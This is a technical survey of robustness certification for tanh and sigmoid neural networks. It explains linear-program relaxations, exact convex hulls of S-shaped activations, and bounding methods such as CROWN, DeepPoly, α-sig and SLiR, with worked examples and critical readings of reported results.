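# Certifying tanh and sigmoid networks: exact convex hulls and decomposed approximations

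## What it means to certify a network, and why activations are the difficulty

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The required behavior is usually robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer. Networks often fail at this. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) shows a photograph that the image classifier MobileNetV2 labels as a Siberian husky and, after a small targeted change to the pixels, as a wallaby. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. An attack on the network can find them, but a failed attack proves little, since a different attack might succeed. A certificate of robustness proves that none exist within a stated distance of the original input.

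Most of the difficulty comes from the activation function. The smooth functions sigmoid and tanh are harder to handle than the piecewise linear function ReLU, which most verification tools target.

### Layers and activations

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feedforward network as a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a vector $x$, computes $z = Wx + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fixed, and applies an activation function to $z$. The result is the input to the next layer. The step from $x$ to $z$ is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Each component $z_j$ is the pre-activation of one neuron, and ReLU, sigmoid and tanh act on each component separately. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

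Without activations the whole chain would collapse into a single affine map. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is $\max(0, z)$. The other two are

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{e^{x}-e^{-x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}}.$$

Sigmoid takes values between 0 and 1, and tanh takes values between −1 and 1. Their derivatives are $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ and $\tanh' = 1-\tanh^2$. These are positive everywhere, so both functions are increasing. Both are steepest at 0, where sigmoid has slope 1/4 and tanh has slope 1.

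The second derivative of each function is a cubic in the function's own value $t$. It is $2t^3-3t^2+t = t(1-t)(1-2t)$ for sigmoid and $2t^3-2t = -2t(1-t^2)$ for tanh. Both are positive for inputs below 0, zero at 0, and negative above 0, so both functions are convex (bending upwards) on the left and concave (bending downwards) on the right, with an inflection point at 0. An increasing function of this kind is called an S-shaped activation.

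Dividing the top and bottom of the tanh fraction by $e^x$ gives $\tanh(x) = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$, so tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid. Affine maps preserve convexity, so any convex region around the sigmoid on $[2l, 2u]$ can be mapped to one around tanh on $[l, u]$. The geometry therefore only has to be worked out for one of the two functions.

### The claim to prove

Take an input $x_0$ that the network assigns to the correct class $c$, and a radius $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x_0$ holds every input whose coordinates each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels this ball is a box in 784 dimensions, and every pixel may move at the same time. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, state robustness as a minimisation. With $f_i(x)$ for the score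 of class $i$, the network is robust on the ball if

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big(f_c(x) - f_i(x)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } i \neq c.$$

The difference in brackets is the margin. With ten classes there are nine minima to bound, and all nine must be positive for the proof to hold.

A verifier is sound if it never leaves out a possible behaviour of the network, so whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it can decide every property put to it. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly stricter definition of soundness, which also requires any counterexample the verifier reports to be real.

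Sound and complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks, but verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Salman and colleagues mention that Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, can take several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation of one input to a network of 300 neurons.

For sigmoid and tanh networks, it is unclear whether a complete method exists. Isac and colleagues proved that deciding such properties exactly, for a set of activations that includes both functions, is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, the question of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. When they wrote, the problem had been open since the 1950s, and they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on these networks. *Verisig* (2018)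 argues that reachability for sigmoid networks becomes decidable if every constraint may be violated by a small amount δ. In practice, work on large sigmoid and tanh networks starts from methods that are sound but incomplete.

### Replacing the curve by a region

These methods turn the minimisation above into a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Solvers can handle LPs with many thousands of variables, and the minimum they find is global. The LP has a variable for every input coordinate, every pre-activation and every neuron's output. It represents the affine layers exactly, because $z = Wx + b$ is already a set of linear equations. The box around $x_0$ is a set of linear inequalities, and the margin is linear in the outputs of the last hidden layer.

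A linear program cannot express the constraint $y = f(z)$ exactly, because its solutions form a bent line or a curve in the plane of $z$ and $y$, and a linear program can only describe convex sets, which contain the whole segment between any two of their points. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PRIMA*, a verifier for general activations, therefore call handling activations the key challenge. Verifiers can instead use a convex relaxation, a convex set that contains every pair $(z, y)$ the activation can produce, and usually other pairs too. The tightest relaxation is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

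How small that set can be depends on how far $z$ can move, so a verifier first needs pre-activation bounds, which are proven limits $l \le z \le u$ for each neuron. Interval arithmetic finds them with the least computation. The lower limit on $z_j$ is the bias $b_j$ plus each positive weight times the lower limit of its input and each negative weight times the upper limit of its input. The upper limit uses the opposite input limits. These bounds are exact in the first layer but too loose in later layers, because the calculation assumes that all of a neuron's inputs can take their worst values at once, even when no single image could produce that combination.

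Tighter bounds take more computation. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, pass linear functions from layer to layer instead of plain numbers, with the same rule for positive and negative weights. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, starts from interval arithmetic and then minimises and maximises each neuron's value with an LP. The tighter limits give a tighter LP, and he can repeat the process. Each round takes two LPs per neuron, and Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons. A loose relaxation in one layer also widens the intervals in the next, which makes the relaxations there looser still.

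### The ReLU triangle

Ehlers's relaxation of a single ReLU is the simplest one in use. If $l \ge 0$ the neuron just passes its input on, $y = z$, and if $u \le 0$ it outputs 0. Both cases are linear and need no relaxation. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, and Ehlers allows all points with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These three inequalities define a triangle that is exactly the convex hull of the ReLU graph on $[l,u]$, so no convex relaxation of one ReLU by itself is tighter. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) still compares its own "absolute-split" relaxation with Ehlers's triangle.

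The triangle is also a small polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. With $l = -2$ and $u = 6$, its vertex representation lists the corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (6, 6). Its halfspace representation lists the inequalities $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y \le 0.75(z+2)$. Both describe the same set, but they suit different operations.

We can form the convex hull of two polytopes by merging their lists of corners. The ReLU graph consists of one segment from (−2, 0) to (0, 0) and another from (0, 0) to (6, 6), and merging their endpoints gives the corners of the triangle. We can intersect two polytopes by merging their lists of inequalities. Adding $x \le 2$ to the three above cuts off the right part of the triangle in one step. If we use the list of corners instead, we have to calculate the points (2, 2) and (2, 3) that replace (6, 6).

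A verifier has to compute convex hulls, which is easy when a region is described by its corners, and then give the LP solver inequalities. Converting between corners and inequalities is trivial in the plane. In general, as Müller and colleagues note, it is NP-hard in both directions, which makes joint regions for several neurons computationally demanding.

### How the linear program gives the verdict

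Every real run of the network satisfies all constraints of the relaxed LP, so the relaxed minimum cannot exceed the true one. If the relaxed minimum of the margin is positive, the true minimum is positive too, and the proof for that class is complete. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the solver may have reached its minimum at a point inside some triangle that the real neuron cannot produce.

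A network from Bollig's notes is small enough to certify by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU neurons with pre-activations $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$. Its output is the first neuron plus the second minus the third, which equals $\max(x_1, x_2)$. Suppose this output is the score of a wrong class, the correct class has a constant score of 7.5, and each input lies within 2 of its value at (5, 3). Then $x_1$ ranges over [3, 7] and $x_2$ over [1, 5]. The wrong score never exceeds 7, so the smallest margin is 0.5 and the classifier is robust for these inputs.

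Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 6], [1, 5] and [−5, −1] for the three pre-activations. The second neuron therefore outputs $x_2$ and the third outputs 0. Only the first is unstable, and its relaxation is the triangle above. Adding the largest outputs of the first two neurons gives an upper bound of 6 + 5 = 11 on the wrong score, but reaching it would require $x_2$ to be 1 and 5 at the same time. The LP gives a tighter bound because it uses the same value of $x_2$ for both neurons. By the upper edge of the triangle, the wrong score is at most $0.75(x_1 - x_2 + 2) + x_2$, and the maximum of this expression is 8, at the input (7, 5).

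| Bound on the wrong score | Largest value | Margin if the correct score is 7.5 | Margin if the correct score is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 11 | −3.5 | −2 |
| LP with the triangle | 8 | −0.5 | 1 |
| True maximum | 7 | 0.5 | 2 |

When the correct score is 9, the LP proves robustness but interval arithmetic does not. When it is 7.5, neither method proves robustness, although no attack exists. The LP fails because at its worst-case input, (7, 5), the first neuron has pre-activation 2 and should output 2, but the triangle allows 3. Running the real network on (7, 5) gives 7, which is below 7.5, so the classification stands. This check is worth making because a misclassification would have been a genuine adversarial example. The triangle is the best possible convex region for the one unstable neuron, but combining the convex hulls of individual activations does not necessarily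 give the convex hull of the whole network.

On real networks, there can be a wide range of perturbation sizes for which neither certification nor attack settles whether an adversarial example exists. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest neuron-by-neuron relaxation for ReLU networks on standard image datasets. The smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the radius that such relaxations could certify.

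### What splitting can and cannot remove

When a proof fails for a ReLU network, splitting the problem into cases can still succeed. In the example, we can split at $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. On one side the unstable neuron outputs exactly $x_1 - x_2$, so the wrong score is $x_1$, at most 7. On the other side the neuron outputs 0 and the wrong score is $x_2$, at most 5. Both halves are LPs that need no relaxation, and together they prove the margin of 0.5. Ehlers's verifier also relies on the fact that the problem becomes a linear program once every ReLU has a fixed side. However, $n$ unstable neurons can require up to $2^n$ cases.

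An S-shaped activation such as tanh or sigmoid is not linear on any interval, because its second derivative is zero only at 0. Splitting the input range still reduces the approximation error. The straight line between two points of the tanh curve whose inputs are $w$ apart differs from the curve by at most about $0.096\,w^2$, so halving the interval divides this bound by four. But the error never reaches zero, however many times the range is split, so a neuron whose input can vary at all needs a relaxation in every case of every split. The convex hull of the activation's graph also has curved edges, which a finite list of linear inequalities cannot describe exactly.

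## One sigmoid neuron: the exact hull and the lines used in its place

On an interval $[l, u]$ around 0, the convex hull of a single sigmoid neuron has an upper and a lower boundary, each generally made up of a piece of the sigmoid curve and a straight segment. The point where the curve and the segment meet is found by solving one equation in one unknown. Verifiers that rely on linear programs replace the curved piece with straight lines, and some choices of lines give a much looser approximation than others.

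### The exact hull

The lower boundary of the hull is the largest convex function that stays on or below $\sigma$ between $l$ and $u$. Left of 0 the sigmoid is convex and can serve as its own boundary. Right of 0 it is concave, so a convex function has to pass underneath it. The boundary therefore follows the curve from $l$ to some point $t$ and then runs straight to the right endpoint $(u, \sigma(u))$. The segment has to leave the curve without a kink, so its slope must equal the slope of the curve at $t$:

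$$\sigma'(t)\,(u-t) = \sigma(u)-\sigma(t), \qquad t<0.$$

The upper boundary is the mirror image. It starts at the left endpoint as a straight segment, touches the curve at a point $s$, and follows the curve from there to $u$:

$$\sigma'(s)\,(s-l) = \sigma(s)-\sigma(l), \qquad s>0.$$

Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, call $s$ the tie point of the interval.

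Neither equation has a closed-form solution, but both are easy to solve numerically. In the first equation, the left side minus the right side has derivative $\sigma''(t)(u-t)$ in $t$. This is positive for every $t<0$, so the difference increases there. The difference is negative when $t$ is very negative and positive at $t=0$, so the equation has exactly one negative root, which bisection finds.

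If the root lies to the left of $l$, the lower boundary is the chord between the two endpoints of the curve, with no curved piece. A verifier can check for this by testing the slope at one end. When $l<0<u$, the lower boundary is the chord if $\sigma'(l)(u-l) \ge \sigma(u)-\sigma(l)$, and the upper boundary is the chord if $\sigma'(u)(u-l) \ge \sigma(u)-\sigma(l)$. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, use this test too, but their printed inequalities have the endpoints where they should have $\sigma$ of the endpoints. As printed, the test could never succeed, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. They also note that the two boundaries cannot both be chords unless $l = u$. If the whole interval lies on one side of 0, one boundary is the chord and the other is the curve itself.

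On $[-2, 2]$ the lower tangent point is $t \approx -0.917$, and by symmetry the upper one is $s \approx 0.917$. Both straight segments have slope of about 0.204, and the area between the two boundaries is about 0.179. Since $t$ depends only on $u$, it is the same for every interval that ends at 2, but the lower boundary is a chord when $l$ is above −0.917. The area is the same for tanh on $[-1, 1]$, because going from sigmoid to tanh halves all widths and doubles all heights.

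### Straight lines in place of the curve

A general LP solver could accept several lines on each side of the curve. The fastest verifiers allow only one above and one below because they work backwards from the margin at the output instead of using an LP solver. They replace each neuron's output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if it is negative. This leaves a linear function of the network's input, and interval arithmetic gives its exact minimum over the box. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) call this backsubstitution in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* and note that, under mild conditions, it gives the same bound as an LP with the same two lines per neuron.

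CROWN, a verifier from 2018, chooses lines that touch the curve. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules. If the interval lies to the right of 0, the lower line is the chord and the upper line is a tangent at any point of the interval. If it lies to the left, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent. If it contains 0, the lower line runs from the right endpoint to a tangent point on the left, and the upper line runs from the left endpoint to a tangent point on the right. These two lines extend the straight segments of the exact hull across the whole interval. CROWN finds the tangent points by binary search.

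The two lines are looser than the exact hull only where they extend past their tangent points. On $[-2, 2]$, the lower line falls below the curve to the left of $t$, reaching 0.065 at −2, where the sigmoid is 0.119. The area between the two lines is about 0.218, which is 22% more than the area of the exact hull.

DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, avoids the search. On an interval containing 0, it uses the smaller of the two end slopes, $\min(\sigma'(l), \sigma'(u))$, for both bounds. The lower bound is the line with that slope through the curve's left endpoint, and the upper bound is the parallel line through its right endpoint. These bounds are sound because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so its slope inside the interval is never below the smaller end slope. They can be loose because the ends are the flattest part of the curve. On $[-2, 2]$, DeepPoly's slope is 0.105, while the curve's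 slope reaches 0.25 at the centre. DeepPoly's lines are 0.342 apart, compared with 0.055 for CROWN's, which are also parallel here.

| Region around $\sigma$ on $[-2, 2]$ | Area | What a verifier has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Box from interval arithmetic | 3.046 | $\sigma$ at both endpoints |
| DeepPoly's two lines | 1.366 | $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ at both endpoints |
| Two lines from the endpoints that touch the curve | 0.218 | a tangent search for each line |
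| The same two, plus the tangents at −2 and 2 | 0.188 | the same searches, then an LP with four lines per neuron |
| Exact hull | 0.179 | the same searches, then a solver that accepts curved constraints |

DeepPoly's region has 7.6 times the area of the exact hull, and using it saves little computation for one neuron. DeepPoly needs only two exponentials because its slope follows from $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. For the exact hull, a bisection that starts from an interval of width 2 takes about 20 steps to locate the tangent point to within two millionths. The bisection can stop early and still give a valid bound if the verifier uses the tangent at the end of the bracket farther from 0. The searches for all neurons in a layer can run in parallel.

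In the fourth row, one extra tangent on each side brings the area to within about 5% of the exact hull, so a few straight lines approximate the curved boundary closely. But backsubstitution no longer applies directly, because it requires choosing a single line to insert.

A verifier can also use the exact hull without an LP solver. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) give neighbouring layers separate copies of the variables they share and use Lagrange multipliers to penalise differences between the copies. This splits the problem into smaller ones, each of which minimises a linear function over the convex hulls of one layer's activations. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the output, so the solver can stop at any time. They develop the method for ReLU and extend it to sigmoid in an appendix. For one sigmoid neuron,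 the small problem is easy even though the hull is curved, because the minimum lies either at an endpoint or where the curve has a slope determined by the linear function.

### Why the smallest area is not always best

Many verifiers choose the pair of lines that encloses the least area. The area under a line over an interval is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best lower line by this measure is the one that is highest at the midpoint. On $[-2, 2]$, that is the line through the curve's right endpoint that is tangent to the curve at −0.917.

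The proof, however, depends on the line's height at the pre-activation where the final bound reaches its minimum, not on its average height. The location of that pre-activation depends on the rest of the network. The inputs that feed one neuron also reach the output through other neurons, which can in effect add a multiple of $z$ to the quantity the verifier minimises. Suppose the verifier has to bound $y - cz$ from below, with $y = \sigma(z)$ and $z$ in $[-2, 2]$.

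| Quantity to minimise | True minimum | With the smallest-area line | With DeepPoly's line | Slope of the best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0.119 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| $y - 0.15z$ | 0.407 | 0.365 | 0.239 | 0.150 |
| $y - 0.25z$ | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.039 | 0.204 |

In the first row the minimum is at $z=-2$. DeepPoly's line meets the curve there and gives the exact answer, while the line with the smallest area falls short by almost half. In the third row the minimum is at $z=2$, and the smallest-area line gives a better bound than DeepPoly's. In the second row neither line is exact, but the tangent at $z = -1.491$, where the curve has slope 0.15, gives the exact answer. For each of these objectives, a single well-chosen line gives the same bound as the full curved hull.

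Tuning the slopes can recover tightness lost by a fixed choice of lines. With the pre-activation bounds held fixed, it can never beat the exact hull of each neuron, because no valid line cuts into the hull. Kern and colleagues note that lines that minimise the area are optimal for their own neuron but may not give the tightest bound on the whole network's output that straight lines can achieve.

### How verifiers tune the slopes

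Certifying a network means choosing thousands of slopes, and every trial choice has to be sound. König and colleagues reduce the choice to two numbers for the whole network, a starting point and a factor. To place an upper line, their search checks whether the tangent at the starting point stays above the curve on the neuron's interval, and if not, multiplies the point by the factor until it does. On $[-2, 2]$ with a starting point of 0.5 and a factor of 1.5, the search would try 0.5 and 0.75 and stop at 1.125, the first value beyond the exact tangent point of 0.917. Neurons with different intervals end up with different tangents. SMAC, a general tool for configuring algorithms, tries 150 combinations of starting point and factor for each image and keeps the one with the best bound on the output.

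They compared this with CROWN on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits), over 16 combinations of network and perturbation radius. The average lower bound on the margin improved by a mean of 25% across these combinations. The largest gain was on a sigmoid network for CIFAR-10 at radius 0.0313, where the average bound rose from −15.6 to −5.5. They report this as a 184% improvement, but they divide by the new value, and dividing by the old value gives 65%.

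These gains certified few additional images. At that radius the number of certified images rose from zero to one, and over all 16 settings it rose from 252 to 260. A bound of −5.5 proves no more than one of −15.6, because both are negative, so only images whose bounds were already close to zero benefit. In six of the settings neither method certified any image, although the bound improved by 10% to 32%. Three of these used the fully connected network, two the tanh network, and one the MNIST network at radius 0.12. The results on the MNIST network are also hard to reconcile, because the tuned method certified four images at radius 0.3 and none at 0.12, although an image that is robust on the larger ball must be robust on the smaller one.

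Chevalier and colleagues give every neuron its own slope and tune all slopes by gradient ascent. For this they need the height of the tangent as a function of its slope $\alpha$, without a search. Setting $\sigma'(x) = \alpha$ and solving for the tangent point gives

$$x = \pm\cosh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\alpha}-1\right),$$

with the plus sign for upper lines and the minus sign for lower ones. The intercept is then $\sigma(x) - \alpha x$. For $\alpha = 0.15$ the formula returns the tangent point −1.491 from the example above.

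A valid lower line has a slope between that of the tangent at $l$ and that of the line through the right endpoint that is tangent to the curve further left. On $[-2, 2]$, these limits are 0.105 and 0.204. The method, α-sig, computes the limits once, before the ascent, by repeatedly replacing the sigmoid with a quadratic and solving the resulting problem exactly. After each gradient step, it clips the slopes to these limits. The ascent problem is not concave, so the ascent might not reach the best slopes, but any slopes within the limits give a sound bound.

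The tests used randomly generated networks with four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons, and compared α-sig with α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN that also tunes its lines by gradient. Each method took 300 steps. α-sig gave the tighter bound on 42 of 60 networks. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, its bound was always tighter, but by about 1% at most. With 5 or 10 neurons, its bound ranged from 28% tighter to 33% looser. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the looser results to the pre-activation bounds, which α-sig took from plain interval arithmetic, while α-CROWN computed better ones. This difference also complicates the speed comparison, in which α-sig was 8 times faster on the largest networks and 360 times faster on the smallest. None of the networks was trained, so the tests do not show how many more images the method would certify.

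The method of Kern and colleagues, SLiR, works for activations with no convenient tangent formula. It fixes a slope $m$ and shifts the line until it is sound, so the upper line is $mx + b$ with

$$b = \max_{x \in [l,u]} \big(f(x) - mx\big).$$

The intercept of the upper line is the maximum of $\sigma(x) - mx$ over the interval, and that of the lower line is the minimum. For sigmoid, the maximum can only occur at an endpoint or where $\sigma'(x) = m$, which happens when $\sigma(x) = \tfrac12 \pm \sqrt{\tfrac14 - m}$, so four evaluations are enough to find it. For $m = 0.15$ on $[-2, 2]$, the upper line is $0.15x + 0.593$ and the lower line is $0.15x + 0.407$.

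Every slope now gives a sound line, but many of these lines are looser than necessary. If $m$ is steeper than any part of the hull's upper boundary, a line with the boundary's steepest slope is tighter everywhere except at one endpoint. In one test, tuning the slopes without limits made the bounds deteriorate sharply after the first step, so SLiR restricts each slope to the range found on the hull.

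On two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, they tested 100 images at radius 8/255, before and after 20 tuning steps per bound:

| | Sigmoid: certified | Sigmoid: total time | Tanh: certified | Tanh: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, untuned | 27 | 16 s | 10 | 19 s |
| SLiR, untuned | 29 | 205 s | 16 | 201 s |
| α-CROWN, tuned | 33 | 3,185 s | 20 | 3,579 s |
| SLiR, tuned | 33 | 4,966 s | 21 | 4,953 s |

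Tuning doubled α-CROWN's count on the tanh network and added six images on the sigmoid network, but took almost 200 times the computation. SLiR starts with better lines, but after tuning the two methods differ by only one image, and SLiR is slower. The paper's headline figure of up to 7.8 times more verified properties matches its result for a different activation, LiSHT, where SLiR certified 86 images and an older general-purpose method certified 11. For sigmoid and tanh, the paper's main contribution is a simpler way to get similar results.

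### The hull over the neuron's whole input

All these lines relate the output $y$ to a single number, the pre-activation $z$. But $z = w \cdot x + b$ combines many inputs, and the hull of the points $(x, y)$ can be much smaller than the region of $(x, y)$ allowed by the hull of the points $(z, y)$.

Carrasco and Muñoz give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1, weights 10 and 5, and bias −10, so $z$ ranges over $[-10, 5]$. At the corner $x = (0, 1)$, the pre-activation is −5 and the neuron outputs 0.007. The exact hull in $z$ and $y$ allows any output up to 0.370 there, because −5 is a weighted average of other pre-activations whose outputs, averaged with the same weights, are higher. The exact hull in $x$ and $y$ allows only 0.007, because a corner of the input box is not a weighted average of other points in the box.

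Carrasco and Muñoz derive this hull for a box of inputs and any continuous activation that is convex or S-shaped. They first simplify the problem without loss of generality: drop inputs with weight zero, flip those with negative weights, and rescale all of them to $[0, 1]$. Let $\hat z$ be the tie point on the full range of $z$, and let $x_i$ be the largest coordinate of a nonzero input $x$. The upper boundary $E(x)$ then has three cases:

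$$E(x)=\begin{cases}\sigma(w\cdot x+b) & \text{if } w\cdot x+b\ge\hat z,\\[4pt] \sigma(b)+\dfrac{\sigma(\hat z)-\sigma(b)}{\hat z-b}\;w\cdot x & \text{if } w\cdot x+b<\hat z\le \dfrac{w\cdot x}{x_i}+b,\\[8pt] \sigma(b)+x_i\left(E_{-i}\!\left(\dfrac{x_{-i}}{x_i}\right)-\sigma(b)\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the input without its $i$-th coordinate, and $E_{-i}$ is the upper boundary for the same neuron with that coordinate fixed at 1.

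The first two cases agree with the one-dimensional hull. In the second, the ray from the origin through $x$ reaches pre-activation $\hat z$ before it leaves the box. Then $x$ lies between two inputs where the one-dimensional boundary equals the neuron's output, so no tighter bound is possible. In the third case, the ray hits a side of the box first. The formula solves the smaller problem on that side, then interpolates between the result and the origin.

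Take $x = (0.1, 0.5)$ in the example, where $\hat z \approx 2.437$. Dividing $x$ by its largest coordinate, 0.5, gives $(0.2, 1)$, where the pre-activation is −3. This is below $\hat z$, so the third case applies. On the side $x_2 = 1$, the neuron is $\sigma(10x_1 - 5)$, a function of one variable with pre-activations in $[-5, 5]$ and a new tie point at about 1.760. Its upper boundary at $x_1 = 0.2$ is 0.257. Since $x$ is halfway between the origin and $(0.2, 1)$, the upper boundary at $x$ is the average of 0.257 and the near-zero output at the origin, which is 0.129. The one-dimensional hull gives an upper bound of 0.259 at $x$, about twice as large.

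The theory for the upper boundary also covers the lower one, because reflecting an S-shaped function through the origin gives another S-shaped function and swaps the two boundaries.

For convex activations such as ReLU, the recursion unrolls into a known closed formula that evaluates the neuron at corners of the box. S-shaped activations have no such simple formula, because the tie point can move each time a coordinate becomes fixed. The recursion still takes little computation, since each step removes one input and evaluating the boundary therefore takes at most $n$ one-dimensional searches for $n$ inputs, or 784 for a first-layer neuron on an MNIST image.

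This makes the hull usable even though no finite list of inequalities describes it. A solver can first compute a candidate solution from a loose relaxation. If the candidate's $y$ lies above $E(x)$, the gradient of $E$, which exists almost everywhere, gives a new inequality that excludes the candidate, and the solver repeats the process.

Carrasco and Muñoz report no computational experiments, so it is unclear how much this would help in certifying a network, but the formula gives some indication. At the centre of the box all coordinates are equal, so the third case never applies and the new boundary is no tighter than the old one. The gain comes at inputs with unequal coordinates and can be large at corners, where backsubstitution evaluates its final bound.

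The box assumption holds exactly in the first layer, where the inputs fill a box. In deeper layers, the inputs depend on one another and usually fill only part of the box defined by their separate limits. The relaxation is still sound there, but it is the hull over a larger set than the network can reach. It also treats each neuron separately, so two neurons with the same inputs each get a tight region, but no constraint directly links their outputs.

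## Groups of neurons: why the exact hull is out of reach

A constraint that links several neurons has to describe their inputs and outputs together. Take a group of $k$ neurons in one layer, write $x_i$ for the pre-activation of neuron $i$ and $y_i = f(x_i)$ for its output, and let $P$ be a polytope in $k$ dimensions that contains every combination of pre-activations the group can receive. The tightest convex relaxation of the group over $P$ is

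$$\operatorname{conv}\{(x_1,\dots,x_k,\,f(x_1),\dots,f(x_k)) : (x_1,\dots,x_k)\in P\}.$$

This set has $2k$ dimensions, so even three neurons need a convex hull in six.

### What a joint region adds

If $P$ is a box, the joint hull is no tighter than the individual neurons' hulls combined, because each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ can vary independently and the convex hull of a product of sets is the product of their hulls. Joint constraints help only when the pre-activations depend on one another, so that $P$ leaves out part of the box.

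Singh, Ganvir and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. The network has inputs $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the pre-activations are $x_1 = a+b$ and $x_2 = a-b$. Each pre-activation ranges over $[-2, 2]$, but $|x_1|+|x_2|$ never exceeds 2. The region $P$ is therefore a diamond with half the area of the box.

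The triangle relaxation gives $y_i \le x_i/2 + 1$ for each neuron. Adding the two inequalities bounds $y_1+y_2$ by $(x_1+x_2)/2 + 2$. But a ReLU outputs $(x+|x|)/2$, so the true sum is $(x_1+x_2)/2 + (|x_1|+|x_2|)/2$, and on the diamond

$$y_1+y_2 \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1.$$

The two triangles cannot supply this constraint, because at $x_1=x_2=0$ they allow both outputs to be 1.

In the example, a neuron in the next layer computes $y_1 + 2y_2$, and the property to prove is that this value never exceeds 4. With triangles, the LP's maximum is 5, at $a=1$ and $b=-1$. At that point $x_1 = 0$, so the first neuron should output 0, but its triangle allows 1. The joint constraint gives $y_1+y_2 \le a+1 \le 2$. Since $y_2$ is also at most 2, $y_1 + 2y_2$ is at most 4, which proves the property.

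The same diamond also helps with tanh, though by less. For a single tanh neuron on $[-2, 2]$, the exact hull allows an output of up to 0.199 at pre-activation 0, because 0 is a weighted average of −2 and 0.77, and the outputs at those two points average to 0.199. Two separate hulls therefore allow a sum of 0.398. Reaching it would require an average of points at which each pre-activation is either −2 or 0.77. The diamond rules this out, because whenever one pre-activation is −2, the other has to be 0. On the diamond,

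$$y_1+y_2 \le 0.639\,(x_1+x_2) + 0.315$$

holds for every real pair of outputs. Up to rounding, it is an equality at the pre-activations (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (0.69, 0.69).

| Largest $y_1+y_2$ allowed at $x_1=x_2=0$ | Separate hulls | Joint hull | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ReLUs on the diamond | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two tanh neurons on the diamond | 0.398 | 0.315 | 0 |

### Three regions that all get called exact

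The word "exact" is ambiguous for groups of tanh or sigmoid neurons, since it can refer to three different sets.

The set defined at the start of this section is the curved hull of the group. For tanh and sigmoid, no finite list of linear inequalities describes it, because its projection onto the plane of $x_1$ and $y_1$ is the curved hull of neuron 1 alone, which is not a polygon.

To get a hull that a computer can list, a verifier cuts $P$ into pieces and bounds each activation on each piece by straight lines, called interval-wise bounds. Each piece becomes a polytope in $2k$ dimensions. The convex hull of all these polytopes, the polytope hull, has finitely many corners and sides, so an algorithm can compute it exactly. But it is larger than the curved hull wherever the lines leave a gap around the curve. ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so the lines leave no gap and the two hulls are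 the same.

The layer hull is the curved hull for all $n$ neurons of a layer together, with the best available polytope as its input region. A verifier that handles neurons in groups of three loses precision relative to the layer hull, even if every group's hull is exact. It ignores relations among more than three neurons, and it usually replaces the true range of the three pre-activations with a simpler region that contains it.

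Müller and colleagues compare PRIMA with an "exact" method on tanh and sigmoid, where "exact" refers to the polytope hull. They note that both methods only approximate the best relaxation of the group, because the interval-wise bounds are inexact.

### What a hull in many dimensions costs

Chazelle (1993), in *An Optimal Convex Hull Algorithm in Any Fixed Dimension*, gave an algorithm that computes the convex hull of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions in time

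$$O\!\left(n \log n + n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}\right).$$

No algorithm can improve on this running time in the worst case, because the hull of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ faces, and listing them takes at least that long. For a group of $k$ neurons, $d$ is $2k$, so the exponent is $k$. The time grows with the square of the number of points for two neurons, the cube for three, and the fourth power for four.

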